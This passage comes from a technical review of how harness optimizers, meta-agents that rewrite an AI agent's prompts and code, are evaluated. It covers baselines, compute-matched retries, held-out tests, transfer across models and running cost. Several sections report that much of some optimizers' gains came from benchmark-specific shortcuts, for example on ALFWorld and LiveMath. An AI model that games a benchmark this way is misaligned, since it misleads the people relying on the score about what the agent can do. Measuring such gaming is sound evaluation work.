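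In the three reasoning domains (mathematics, science and competitive programming), the typical standard deviation is about 0.08, but two results account for more than half of the total variance. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.317, 0.700 and 0.033 on mathematics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.565, 0.585 and 0.000 on science. Lu and colleagues trace several of the zeros in their results to agents that ran out of time without having saved partial answers.

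A mean is a poor summary when one of three runs fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks fourth of seven optimizers on science by its mean of 0.383, but second by its median of 0.565. Three runs are also too few to estimate how often it fails, since one failure in three gives a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 91% for the failure rate. Lu and colleagues publish every run, so readers can see that one failed and two went well, which a mean and standard deviation alone would not show.

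Whether the median or the mean is more useful depends on how someone plans to use the optimizer. A developer who tests each new agent before deploying it would notice a score of zero and run the optimizer again, so the median is closer to what that developer would get. If nobody checks the result, failed agents get deployed too, so the mean and the failure rate matter more.

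## What should the improved agent be compared with?

Lift compares the submitted agent with the starting harness. That shows whether the optimizer achieved anything, but an agent can beat a weak starting harness and still be worse than one anyone could have downloaded. It can also score higher only because it makes more attempts at each task. Each comparison below rules out a different explanation for the higher score.

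| Compared with | What a win rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The untouched starting harness | The target model would have scored as well with no changes | The starting harness may have been weak |
| An off-the-shelf harness | A user could have done as well by installing an existing agent | Nobody had adapted the existing agent to the task |
| A prompt-only optimizer | Better prompts would have been enough | The gain may come from a better search, not from editing code |
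| Human engineers with the same budget | An expert would have done as well | More compute might have done as well |
| The starting harness with more attempts | Extra compute would have been enough | The gain may not carry over to new tasks |

### Off-the-shelf harnesses

Ursekar and colleagues ran five existing agents, unmodified, on the four tasks in HarnessOpt-Bench. The table compares the best of them with the agents that the optimizers submitted. The submitted agents' test scores are calculated from their normalized gains. The fourth column is for the optimizer setup with the best average rank.

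| Task | Starting harness | Average submitted agent | Submitted by claude-opus-5 in opencode | Best off-the-shelf harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.73 (mini-swe-agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.70 (mini-swe-agent) |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.61 (OpenCode) |
| GAIA | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.51 (OpenHands) |

The average submitted agent scored below the best off-the-shelf harness on every task. Claude-opus-5 beat that harness on two of the four tasks, but each lead is only about one and a half standard errors. On Terminal-Bench, the comparison also depends on the version of OpenCode. The version that HarnessOpt-Bench also used as a starting harness scored 0.38. Counting that version instead would make Goose the best off-the-shelf harness at 0.43, slightly behind claude-opus-5.

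The best of five existing harnesses is a demanding standard, because a user would not know in advance which one to install. Mini-swe-agent was the best of them on two tasks and the worst on GAIA. Still, the large lifts look more modest next to these results. Much of the optimizers' gain on OfficeQA, for example, came from bringing a deliberately plain agent up to the level of a good general-purpose one.

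*HarnessFlow* reports a clearer win. Its optimized agents averaged 69.5% on held-out tasks from six benchmarks, compared with 58.6% for the starting harnesses. Claude Code, OpenHands, Hermes and Codex each averaged between 61.7% and 64.8% with the same model, tools and limits per task, but they had no tuning, while the optimizer had 15 attempts to adapt its harness to each benchmark. Meta-Harness, which also had 15 attempts, beat Codex by only 0.7 points. An optimized agent can therefore be better than a general one at a single recurring task, but this may take a good search method as well as the chance to specialize.

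### Prompt-only optimizers

GEPA is an established method in which a language model reflects on failures and evolves better text. In VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues compared GEPA with two versions of their own agent. The "resources only" version could edit only the target agent's prompts, tool descriptions and parameters, and GEPA was limited to the same parts. Both averaged 0.54 across the five tasks, while the default version, which could edit everything, averaged 0.61.

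| Task | Start | GEPA | Resources only | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| TAU-Bench Retail | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| SimpleQA | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| MATH | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Ursekar and colleagues suggest that the gap of 0.07 comes from broader changes to the harness. That is plausible, but the two prompt-only methods' scores differ much more on individual tasks than on average. On GAIA, GEPA achieved about three quarters of the default agent's gain. About half of the overall gap comes from the customer-service task, where GEPA gained nothing.

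Access to the code was also not enough by itself. Plain Claude Code could change anything but averaged 0.53, slightly below GEPA. In VeRO's own agent, more than half of the attempted changes after the first round involved prompts, even when the optimizer could have changed the code. A prompt-only baseline is therefore worth including whenever someone claims an optimizer needs access to the whole harness.

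### Human engineers

The Meta-Agent Challenge compares its optimizers with what Lu and colleagues call human baselines. For software repair and terminal tasks, these are the established agents Terminus-2 and OpenHands. For mathematics, science and competitive programming, the baseline appears to be a minimal agent with a standard prompt, which Lu and colleagues describe as a lower bound.

Only 5 of 39 combinations of model and domain averaged above the human baseline, three of them by less than 0.02. The other two were Claude Opus 4.7 on terminal tasks (0.393 against 0.326) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics (0.783 against 0.733). In software repair, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.609, above OpenHands (0.544) but below Terminus-2 (0.637).

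These results don't show how the optimizers compare with experts. The people who built Terminus-2 and OpenHands had no 24-hour limit, and they didn't design their agents for this target model. In the reasoning domains, the baseline is a minimal agent, so falling short of it is worse than falling short of an expert, and beating it is a smaller achievement.

Tsui and colleagues include scores for a human-written skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The skill raised the OfficeQA score from 0.221 to 0.459, about as much as GEPA did, but lowered the ALFWorld score from 0.731 to 0.567. They took these scores from an earlier paper and don't report how much time or what evaluation budget the skill's author had.

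Ursekar and colleagues list the lack of human baselines among VeRO's limitations. The later comparisons described above don't fill this gap, because they use finished agents or a finished skill. A direct test would give several engineers the same starting harness, development cases and number of rollouts as the optimizer, and record their hours. It would need several engineers because one person's result, like the result of one optimization run, could be unusually good or bad.

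### Spending the same compute on retries

An optimized harness often does more work on each task, as in the OfficeQA run that went up to six parallel attempts. The search for a better harness also uses many rollouts. That compute could instead go toward more attempts at each task with the original harness, a strategy known as test-time scaling.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, by Yike Wang and colleagues, tests this alternative. It compares four methods that each get five attempts per task:

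- In parallel sampling, the agent makes five independent attempts with the same harness, and one of them becomes the answer.
- In sequential refinement, the harness also stays the same, but each attempt after the first begins with a summary of the previous one.
- In harness evolution, a meta-agent (the optimizer) revises one harness shared by all tasks. There are five rounds, with one rollout per task in each.
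- In harness scaling, the meta-agent revises a separate harness for each task between attempts.

Harness evolution is meant to produce a reusable agent, which is what most of the benchmarks above measure. Harness scaling instead produces a harness for a single task, so it is another way of using extra compute on that task.

For harness evolution, Yike Wang and colleagues used an existing method, Agentic Harness Engineering. They disabled its search for ready-made harnesses elsewhere, so any gain had to come from feedback. The starting harness had a single command-line tool and no memory or skills. The same model served as both target and optimizer, and they repeated everything with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

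### Results on terminal tasks

The experiment used the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired edition. In one version, no method had access to the tests that determine whether a task is solved. The agent therefore had to judge its own work, and in parallel sampling the model made five attempts and picked the one that looked best. In the other version, every method could use the test results as feedback and to choose the answer.

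The table shows percentages averaged over the three models, with two runs each. Pass@5 is the share of tasks solved by at least one of five attempts, and pass@1 is meant to be the success rate of a single answer.

| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
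| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution scored 0.8 points below a single attempt with the untouched harness and 4.9 points below parallel sampling. The 0.8-point difference is within the noise and comes entirely from GPT-5.4, whose score fell from 75.3 to 69.7 while the other two models gained slightly. The 4.9-point difference is more convincing. It is nearly three standard errors if rollouts vary as much as they do in HarnessOpt-Bench, although this estimate ignores variation between searches.

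Doubling the budget to ten attempts didn't help harness evolution much. When Yike Wang and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 without tests, harness evolution scored 71.9, compared with 73.6 for parallel sampling.

### Is choosing with the task's own tests fair?

With tests, parallel sampling leads harness evolution by more than 12 points on pass@1, but the comparison is misleading because parallel sampling returns any attempt that passes the tests. Its pass@1 is therefore the starting harness's pass@5, which is why the pass@1 and pass@5 columns both show 82.0. The evolved harness has to succeed in one attempt, without seeing the tests for it.

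A fairer comparison gives both sides the same number of attempts. With one attempt, the evolved harness scored 69.7 and the starting harness 67.6, a gain of 2.1 points. With five, harness evolution solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once and parallel sampling solved 82.0%. That 3-point deficit comes entirely from the weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 64.6 with evolution and 74.1 with parallel sampling. The two stronger models averaged about 86 with either method.

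Retrying with tests is a realistic alternative only in some applications. A programmer may already have a test suite that can reject a bad patch, so making five attempts is cheap and sensible. Someone asking questions about company documents has no answer key to check the attempts against. Choosing among attempts with the tests gained 14.4 points over a single attempt, while letting the model choose among its own attempts gained 4.1, which suggests how much the tests matter.

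Matching the budget on a fixed set of tasks also treats a reusable harness too harshly in one respect. Five attempts cost five rollouts on every task, forever. A search costs $S$ rollouts once, so over $N$ later tasks the average cost is

$$1 + \frac{S}{N}$$

rollouts per task, assuming that a rollout costs the same before and after optimization. With $S = 225$ and $N = 1{,}000$, that is about 1.2 rollouts per task instead of 5. A user with many similar tasks might reasonably prefer the evolved harness even if retries scored a little higher. But this argument works only if the harness also helps on tasks outside the search.

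### The held-out split

To test that, Yike Wang and colleagues split the 89 tasks into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. They evolved a harness on the training tasks with access to the tests, chose a version by its validation score, and ran it on the test tasks.

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
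| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 | -1.4 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 | 0.0 |

With ten rounds instead of five, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.0, slightly below its starting score.

This negative result is important, but the experiment was small. It ran 34 tasks twice each, so each nonzero change in the table amounts to about one rollout out of 68. Under the same noise assumption as before, the average gain has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with a true gain of 10 points, but a gain of 5 remains possible. The validation set was also too small for choosing well, because each of its ten tasks was worth 10 points.

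Yike Wang and colleagues conclude that harness evolution is prone to severe overfitting, which seems too strong. In the experiment on all 89 tasks, the evolved harness gained only 2.1 points in a single attempt, so there was little gain to lose. Many of the edits they describe are also general, such as reminders about the remaining turns and a check that the required files exist before the agent stops. A simpler explanation is that these edits were reasonable but made little difference, because most of the remaining failures came from hard tasks that no change to the harness seemed to affect.

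*BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on a different kind of task. Its agents had four hours to make real software projects run faster, and the score was the best speedup that kept the program correct. A harness evolved on 40 training tasks and chosen on 10 validation tasks averaged a speedup of 1.28 on 50 held-out tasks, while the unchanged harness averaged 1.44. The evolved harness hadn't consistently improved during training either, so this too looks more like a failure to find useful changes than overfitting.

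### Splitting a gain into its sources

A baseline with the same compute can also show how much of a particular gain comes from extra attempts. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, build two additional agents for each optimized one. The first is the starting harness scaled up to use as much compute per task as the optimized harness, for example by running it several times and taking a majority vote. The second is the optimized harness with any benchmark-specific shortcuts removed. Write $H^+$ for the optimized harness, and $H_0^{\text{scaled}}$ and $H^+_{\text{neutral}}$ for the two additional ones. The gain then has three parts:

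$$\begin{aligned} T &= S(H_0^{\text{scaled}}) - S(H_0) \\ O &= S(H^+) - S(H^+_{\text{neutral}}) \\ G &= S(H^+_{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scaled}}) \end{aligned}$$

$T$ is the part of the improvement that extra compute can explain, $O$ is the part due to detected shortcuts, and $G$ is the rest. Suppose an agent's score improves from 0.40 to 0.70. If the starting harness scores 0.50 with extra compute and the optimized harness scores 0.62 without its detected shortcuts, then $T = 0.10$, $O = 0.08$ and $G = 0.12$. $G$ is an upper limit on the improvement that might generalize, because some shortcuts may go unnoticed.

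The result depends on the rule for combining attempts. A majority vote needs no answer key, but Ding and colleagues also allow pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts is right. In practice, the starting harness would have no answer key to pick out the right attempt, so pass@10 makes $T$ too high and $G$ too low.

They applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and optimization method, 21 of which had a statistically significant gain on the cases used for the search. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%. The averages for each benchmark, calculated from their results, vary widely:

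| Benchmark | Settings | Shortcuts | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative generation) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Without ALFWorld and LiveMath, shortcuts would account for only 3% of the average gain and extra compute for 32%. It makes sense that extra compute would explain most of the improvement on CREATE, because that benchmark rewards a large pool of varied answers.

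A large remainder doesn't guarantee that a harness will work on new tasks. In two of the five SWE-bench settings, the method attributed the whole gain to the remainder, but the optimized harness did worse than the starting one on held-out tasks. Those gains may have been luck or a kind of overfitting that the method missed. A benchmark therefore needs both a compute-matched baseline and a held-out test.

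### Gains on games

Yike Wang and colleagues did find large gains on games. They argue that terminal tasks leave little room for a better harness, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that the model can solve at all. They therefore turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human:

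$$\min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 0.25. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions in each of the 25 public games. The setups below all used VISTA, an existing harness for visual games, but differed in what the agent could change while playing.

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
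|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sequential refinement) | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its own notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its notes, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Being able to change the whole harness raised both scores by about 80%. The score rose in 19 games and fell in 4 with Claude Opus 4.8, and rose in 18 and fell in 6 with GPT-5.6 Terra, so a few lucky games can't explain the result.

The agents gained mainly by writing small programs for themselves. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the shapes on the screen. It cleared only one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could change only its notes. When it could write programs, it wrote one that compared the shapes pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

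Two features of this experiment limit what it shows about optimizers. The agents used harness scaling, so each adapted to the game it was playing and didn't have to produce a harness for other games. The budget also counted only game actions, not the model's reasoning or its tool calls, and agents that could write tools ran them 132 or 197 times per game on average. A baseline with the same number of tokens would show how much of the gain came from that extra work.

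The gains were smaller in a second set of games, where both methods had 12 hours each. On five games from EdgeBench, including NetHack and a theme park simulator, harness scaling raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

Tan and colleagues also found that revising the harness for the current task worked better than reusing one. On their four-hour software tasks, harness scaling reached an average speedup of 1.54, compared with 1.44 for the unchanged harness. Their own system, in which the agent decides when to pause and revise its harness, reached 1.70.

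Yike Wang and colleagues report that VISTA has since reached a perfect score on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, so these games are no longer a good test for large gains with the strongest models. The harness still matters a lot with weaker models. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, scored 4.6 in plain Codex and 21.1 in VISTA, though it couldn't change either harness.

### Why did AGL-SKILL find large held-out gains?

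The average on Terminal-Bench was zero, whereas Tsui and colleagues' optimizers improved the target agent on held-out cases from all five of their benchmarks. The table shows the average for optimizers without guidance. The last two columns show the lifts of GEPA and of SkillOpt, which makes small edits to a skill and keeps those that improve the score.

| Benchmark | Start | Optimized | Lift | GEPA's lift | SkillOpt's lift |
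|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 0.277 | 0.694 | 0.417 | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| OfficeQA | 0.322 | 0.539 | 0.217 | 0.232 | 0.267 |
| ALFWorld | 0.578 | 0.998 | 0.420 | 0.082 | 0.127 |
| SearchQA | 0.764 | 0.824 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| LiveMath | 0.261 | 0.649 | 0.388 | 0.125 | 0.181 |

Tsui and colleagues emphasize that their optimizers had the highest final score on every benchmark. But they took the GEPA and SkillOpt results from the SkillOpt paper instead of rerunning the methods, and that paper started from a different agent. On OfficeQA, that agent's starting score was 0.221, and GEPA and SkillOpt both raised the score by more than the coding agents did. The other four comparisons favor the coding agents, but running every method from the same starting agent would give much better evidence.

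The choice of tasks explains part of the contrast with Terminal-Bench. On ALFWorld and LiveMath, the gains came largely from shortcuts that also work on held-out cases. Ding and colleagues independently found similar shortcuts on both benchmarks. Without those two benchmarks, the average lift is 0.23, still far from zero.

Extra compute could explain some of the rest. On the other three benchmarks, the optimized agents cost more to run than the starting agent, and on OfficeQA the optimizers typically added model calls. Tsui and colleagues did not test the starting agent with the same compute. On SpreadsheetBench, most runs added a step that retries after the generated program crashes. These retries are well targeted, though, because the agent will also be able to detect crashes in real use.

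The target model is a less likely explanation. Tsui and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini, which gained nothing on the held-out terminal tasks. *HarnessFlow* reports an average gain of 10.9 points on its own held-out tasks with the same model. With the stronger GPT-5.4, the average score on three benchmarks rose from 74.2% to 83.6%, while the cost per task fell from \$0.23 to \$0.21. On AppWorld, one of the three, the score rose by 8.5 points and the cost fell by about a third. Retries can't easily explain an improvement that also lowers the cost.

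The optimizers differed a lot. On Terminal-Bench, each model had to improve its own harness in a fixed loop of five rounds. Tsui and colleagues used claude-opus-5 and gpt-5.6-sol, which are much stronger than the target model and could choose what to test. A stronger optimizer may notice problems that the target model would miss in its own work.

The starting point probably mattered too. The terminal agent already solved 63% of the held-out tasks, while the spreadsheet agent solved 28%. In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues found that optimizers did improve held-out terminal scores when starting from a weak harness, so a reusable improvement is possible on terminal tasks.

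The studies differ in all of these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters most. The most informative next experiment would be to run a strong optimizer such as claude-opus-5 on the same 45, 10 and 34 terminal tasks, starting from the same harness. If it still gained nothing, the tasks or the starting harness would more likely be the reason. Giving the starting agents in AGL-SKILL several attempts per case, without exceeding the running cost of the optimized agents, would show how much of the gain in AGL-SKILL a user could get without an optimizer.

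## Does the gain carry over to other models, tasks and running costs?

In the OfficeQA run described at the start, one of the optimizer's repairs recovered tool calls that deepseek-v4-flash had written into its text. That repair should also help with new OfficeQA questions, so it raises the test score, but it does nothing for a target model that already formats its tool calls correctly.

If a test split comes from the same benchmark and is run with the same target model, tools and scoring program as the search, it checks only whether a gain extends to more cases of the same kind. The test score also doesn't include what the improved agent costs to run.

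### Other target models

In VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues took the best candidates from their orchestrator setup, which used GPT-4.1 mini as the target model, and ran them unchanged with other models. The table shows the lifts for the candidates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced. A dash marks a combination they did not run.

| Task | GPT-4.1 mini (used in the search) | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B |
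|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-Bench Retail | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.22 | – | – | – |
| GAIA | +0.13 | +0.07 | – | -0.06 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| SimpleQA | +0.11 | +0.02 | – | 0.00 | – | – |
| GPQA | +0.05 | +0.02 | -0.05 | – | +0.04 | -0.07 |

The retail gain clearly carried over, amounting to about 28 of 115 tasks on GPT-4.1. The reversal on GAIA with Gemini is much less certain, because the loss is five of 87 questions, about one standard error.

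Ursekar and colleagues conclude that gains persist within a model family and may turn into losses outside it. The table supports this only weakly, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly as much of the retail gain as GPT-4.1 did, and both Qwen models gained about as much on GAIA. The study has no results for the retail agent with Gemini or Qwen. It covers 22 of 40 possible combinations, counting the candidates from a second optimizer, GPT-5.2-Codex. Ursekar and colleagues attribute the gap to limited compute.

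HarnessOpt-Bench includes a far more complete test. Ursekar and colleagues rescored all 180 final candidates from the main experiment on two target models per task that the optimizers had never used. They measured each gain against the starting harness running on the same new model. The averages below come from their results for the 15 pairings of optimizer model and coding harness.

| Task | Gain on the search target | Gain on the first unseen target | Gain on the second unseen target |
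|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.47 (deepseek-v4-flash) | 0.04 (gpt-5.4-mini) | 0.24 (grok-build-0.1) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.30 (deepseek-v4-flash) | 0.10 (gpt-5.4-mini) | 0.01 (grok-build-0.1) |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.13 (grok-build-0.1) | 0.02 (gpt-5.4-mini) | 0.03 (gpt-oss-120b) |

On these three tasks, the candidates kept between 18% and 29% of their gain on average. GAIA is different because its stub scores zero with every model, so any working agent counts as a gain. With gpt-5.6-luna, many GAIA candidates gained more than they had with the original target.

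The gain with gpt-5.4-mini on OfficeQA seems more likely to be small because the candidates in HarnessOpt-Bench were fitted to deepseek-v4-flash than because gpt-5.4-mini had no room to improve. When Tsui and colleagues had optimizers work with gpt-5.4-mini directly, the optimizers reached a normalized gain of 0.32 on OfficeQA, though from a different starting agent and on different test cases.

Results in other studies range from large gains to large losses. In *Reinforcement Building*, a harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 percentage points but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2. The harness built for Gemma raised Gemma's rate by 32.2 points. *Harness^2* (2026) moved one harness to three other models and found gains of 0.3 to 17.3 points on code tasks.

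The optimization method may also affect how well gains transfer. *AutoSaddler* took several harnesses that had been optimized on Claude Opus 4.6 and ran them on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Its own harness beat the default agent by 5.6 points, while the one from Meta-Harness beat it by only 0.2. Two other papers also report good transfer for the methods they propose. *HarnessCompass* (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8% with a harness evolved on GPT-5.4, and *MemoHarness* (2026) improved all six new models it tried, by an average of 0.098. *MemoHarness* used only 18 tasks for this evaluation, so the average gain is less than two tasks.

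### Why the ranking survives when the gains shrink

Ursekar and colleagues also ranked the optimizers again, using each one's gain averaged over all three target models. Every pair of optimizers they could tell apart before kept the same winner, and they could now tell one more pair apart.

Optimizers can keep the same ranking after losing much of their gain if they all lose similar proportions. Suppose optimizer A gains 0.45 on the search target and B gains 0.30, and each keeps a fifth of its gain on a new model. A still leads, by 0.09 to 0.06, but the gap has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.03, so detecting it would take about 25 times as many runs at the same noise level.

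The check is also easier to pass than it sounds, because the average includes the search target. If neither A nor B kept any gain on the two new models, their averages would be 0.15 and 0.10, and A would still rank above B. Ranking the models on the unseen targets alone is a stricter test. The last column below shows this ranking, which is approximate because the published gains are rounded.

| Model | Average rank, search target | All three targets | Two unseen targets only |
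|---|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-5 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| kimi-k3 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 3.12 | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 3.12 | 3.75 | 3.81 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 4.88 | 4.62 | 4.44 |

The order stays the same on the unseen targets, which is good evidence that the ranking doesn't only reflect fit to one target model. However, claude-opus-5's lead over the next model falls from 1.6 places to 0.7, and gpt-5.6-terra's deficit shrinks by a similar amount. Some pairs that were separated might not be on the unseen targets alone.

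Some of the gain was lost because the target model's API rejected the harness's requests, for example over a parameter it didn't accept. This happened in 24 of the 356 new evaluations, and the candidate scored zero each time. All but one of these failures were on GAIA, where grok-build-0.1's API rejected requests from every gpt-5.6-sol candidate. The drop in gpt-5.6-sol's rank on GAIA is large enough to explain its whole fall from 3.12 to 3.75. A developer could probably fix such an error in minutes, so a benchmark should report harnesses that fail this way separately from those that run but don't help.

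### Other tasks

An edit can improve accuracy on one kind of question and reduce it on another, even when the target model stays the same. In one of VeRO's runs on the simple GAIA agent, the optimizer added a tool that verified answers in several steps. Accuracy rose by 5.75 points on GAIA but fell by 17.8 points on SimpleQA. Ursekar and colleagues attribute the drop to the overhead that the tool added to simple factual questions.

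These changes amount to only five questions out of 87 and eight out of 45, so they could be due to chance. But the same candidate lost 5.4 points on the much larger FACTS test, which is harder to attribute to chance. Another run with the same instructions added Wikipedia search and better error handling, and it gained more than 10 points on all three tests. Access to more information probably helps with most questions, whereas a long checking procedure helps with only some.

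Moving to a new benchmark is a harder test. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, evolved a coding agent with Meta-Harness on 100 tasks from one benchmark and tested it on another, DeepSWE v1.1. The score rose on the first and fell from 73.2% to 69.0% on the second. They split such changes into two parts. If $p_0$ is the success rate of the starting harness, $r$ the share of its failures that the new harness solves, and $q$ the share of its successes that the new harness loses, then

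$$\Delta = (1 - p_0)\,r - p_0\,q$$

The score rises only if $q < r(1 - p_0)/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the starting score, $r$ is the share of failures the optimizer recovers, and $q$ is the share of successes it loses. This means $q$ can be up to about three times $r$ when the starting score is 0.24, but only 0.37 times $r$ when it is 0.73. The Meta-Harness agent recovered 47% of the failures, so it would have broken even by losing 17% of the successes, but it lost 23% and the score fell.

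Some of these recoveries and losses come from variation between rollouts rather than from the harness. If rollouts vary as much as they do in HarnessOpt-Bench, rerunning an unchanged agent would both recover and lose about 8 points. The net change is therefore more informative than the recoveries or the losses alone.

Xia and colleagues' method adds advice that appears only in certain situations and discards advice that depends on the solution to the original task. It gained between 1.1 and 7.9 points in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark they tested. The number of source tasks seemed to matter. In the setting where they varied it, the evolved harness lost 3.2 points on DeepSWE with 25 source tasks and gained 3.2 with 100.

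*Harmony Harness* (2026) also separates general from benchmark-specific parts, and loads only the general ones on a new benchmark. When transferred from each of two secure-coding benchmarks to the other, it gained 14.2 and 23.3 points, while Meta-Harness fell below the baseline in both directions. Li and colleagues instead keep the starting harness available and let a router choose it for unfamiliar tasks. The router chose it for all 49 tasks with new applications, which avoided the loss seen with Meta-Harness but also produced no gain.

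An optimized harness can raise average accuracy on new tasks yet leave more cases unsolved after many attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* tested an optimized classification harness on three new sets of labels. Single-attempt accuracy rose slightly on two of them, but the share of cases solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by 6 to 11 percentage points on all three. The harness chose its prompt by rules such as whether there were at least 30 labels, and such a threshold may well fit the original tasks better than new ones.

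### What the improved agent costs to run

In HarnessOpt-Bench, larger gains tended to come with more target-model tokens per rollout on three of the four tasks. The rank correlations were 0.82 on OfficeQA, 0.77 on GAIA and 0.71 on Terminal-Bench, but -0.03 on BrowseComp-Plus. Ursekar and colleagues do not include token use in the score. Some of the extra use looks avoidable. On OfficeQA, claude-opus-5 gained 0.63 in opencode with 1.1 million tokens per rollout, and 0.60 in Claude Code with 2.6 million, although the second figure varied a lot between runs.

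Optimization can also make an agent slower. In one VeRO run on the sophisticated GAIA agent, the optimizer added aggressive retries and several verification passes. Accuracy on FACTS rose from 64.7% to 70.3%, but the average time per question rose from 26.6 to 107.8 seconds. A candidate from another run reached 69.7% at 45.7 seconds per question. Ursekar and colleagues set timeouts but didn't count running time toward the budget, so the optimizer had little incentive to choose the faster design. The agents ran about twice as fast with the optimizer's Evidence-Based instructions, which discouraged complex new tools, as with its Tool-Centric instructions.

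In the AGL-SKILL experiments, Tsui and colleagues told every optimizer to keep any increase in running cost minimal, but the cost still rose on three of the five benchmarks. The table shows the average cost of one pass over the test split for optimizers without guidance.

| Benchmark | Test cases | Cost of one pass | Change from the starting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 280 | \$4.05 | Higher |
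| OfficeQA | 172 | \$3.59 | Higher |
| SearchQA | 1,400 | \$2.45 | Higher |
| LiveMath | 125 | \$1.46 | About a third lower |
| ALFWorld | 134 | \$0.29 | Lower, almost zero |

The two decreases came largely from the shortcuts described earlier, which replaced calls to the model. Tsui and colleagues also tried a two-phase variant, in which the optimizer spent the second half of its budget trying to cut the running cost without lowering the score. The resulting agents were no cheaper to run on average.

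For an agent in regular use, the cost of running it soon matters more than the cost of optimizing it. An OfficeQA optimization with a nominal \$5 budget cost \$5.34, and the resulting agents cost about 2 cents per question. After roughly 280 questions, the user has spent more on running the agent than on optimizing it.

Higher accuracy doesn't always cost more. *HarnessFlow* reports an average of \$0.23 per task for its optimized agents, compared with \$0.40 to \$0.56 for the hand-built ones, which also scored lower. But a low cost may not carry over to another model. Liu and Han found that the most expensive of three coding harnesses cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

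### Ways to score cost

The simplest option is to cap the tokens, money or time that the finished agent may use per case. A cap is easy to enforce and matches a real constraint, such as a customer who won't wait more than a minute. But it doesn't reward savings below the limit, so an optimizer has an incentive to use the whole allowance.

A penalty that counts every token changes the score to $S - \lambda C$, where $C$ is the average cost per case and $\lambda$ is how much accuracy a dollar is worth. On OfficeQA, agents built by claude-sonnet-5 in mini-swe-agent scored about 0.70 using 0.6 million tokens per question, and those built by claude-opus-5 scored about 0.78 using 1.8 million. If a million tokens cost \$0.10, each additional correct answer from the second group costs about \$1.40. No single $\lambda$ suits every user, because that price is cheap for a financial analyst but expensive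 for a free chatbot.

The form of the penalty can also favor some agents for odd reasons. *MoMHa* (2026) uses a joint score that has the logarithm of the token count in its denominator. When the target models reasoned at length regardless of the harness, this score favored a rival method that added fewer tokens, although the rival and MoMHa were about equally accurate.

Reporting accuracy and cost as a pair avoids choosing an exchange rate between them and shows which agents no other agent beats on both. *JIT-Agent* (2026) presents its results this way. One of its agents scores 70.3 at \$0.095 per case, while a fixed harness scores 74.2 at \$0.197. *HarnessPro* (2026) uses both measures during the search, discarding candidates below a minimum performance and keeping a cheap, a balanced and a high-performing version. Pairs don't always give a ranking, though, since neither of two optimizers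 may be better on both measures.

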